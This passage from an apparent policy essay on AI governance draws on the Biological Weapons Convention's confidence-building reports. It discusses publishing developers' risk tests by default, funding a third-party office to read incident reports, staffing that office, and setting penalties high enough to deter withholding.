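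Publication by default would take little effort. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page links to a state's report only if that state has consented to make it public. Reversing this rule would put the burden on whoever wants secrecy. For AI, a developer could have to publish its risk tests unless it gave a specific reason for withholding them. The management school favors openness because it helps the parties solve problems together. Openness also helps enforcement, since Downs and colleagues quote the management school's own argument that cheating is less rewarding when it is likely to be discovered, even without sanctions. But companies may write less in a public document than in a confidential one.

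Volunteers can't see confidential reports, so the best remedy is to pay someone to read them. The BWC has no paid reader. Shoker and colleagues concluded that sharing AI incidents would need funding and a reliable third party with enough staff to handle the reports and keep the database accurate. Their participants suggested an office in an existing government agency or a new international institution.

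Such an office might find it hard to hire good people, who could earn more at the companies whose reports they read. Wasil and colleagues cite a 1946 American report on nuclear control, which warned that a job consisting only of policing "does not appeal to the imagination". They suggest that technical experts would prefer an organisation with a more constructive purpose. An office that read incident reports and also worked on preventing further incidents would probably attract them more than one that only checked for missing forms.

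Penalties are the enforcement school's remedy, and Downs and colleagues give a rule for setting them. A penalty must take away at least as much as the offender could gain by cheating, whatever the harm to others. California's maximum of $1 million per violation might persuade a developer to finish a form on time. It is unlikely to persuade one to publish a test result that could delay a profitable release, although the EU's 3 per cent of turnover might. Penalties also work better after the other remedies. If many companies are silent because the form is confusing, a regulator that fines every silent company will mostly punish those that were confused. Once those companies have had help and are reporting, the regulator can investigate the few that are still silent.
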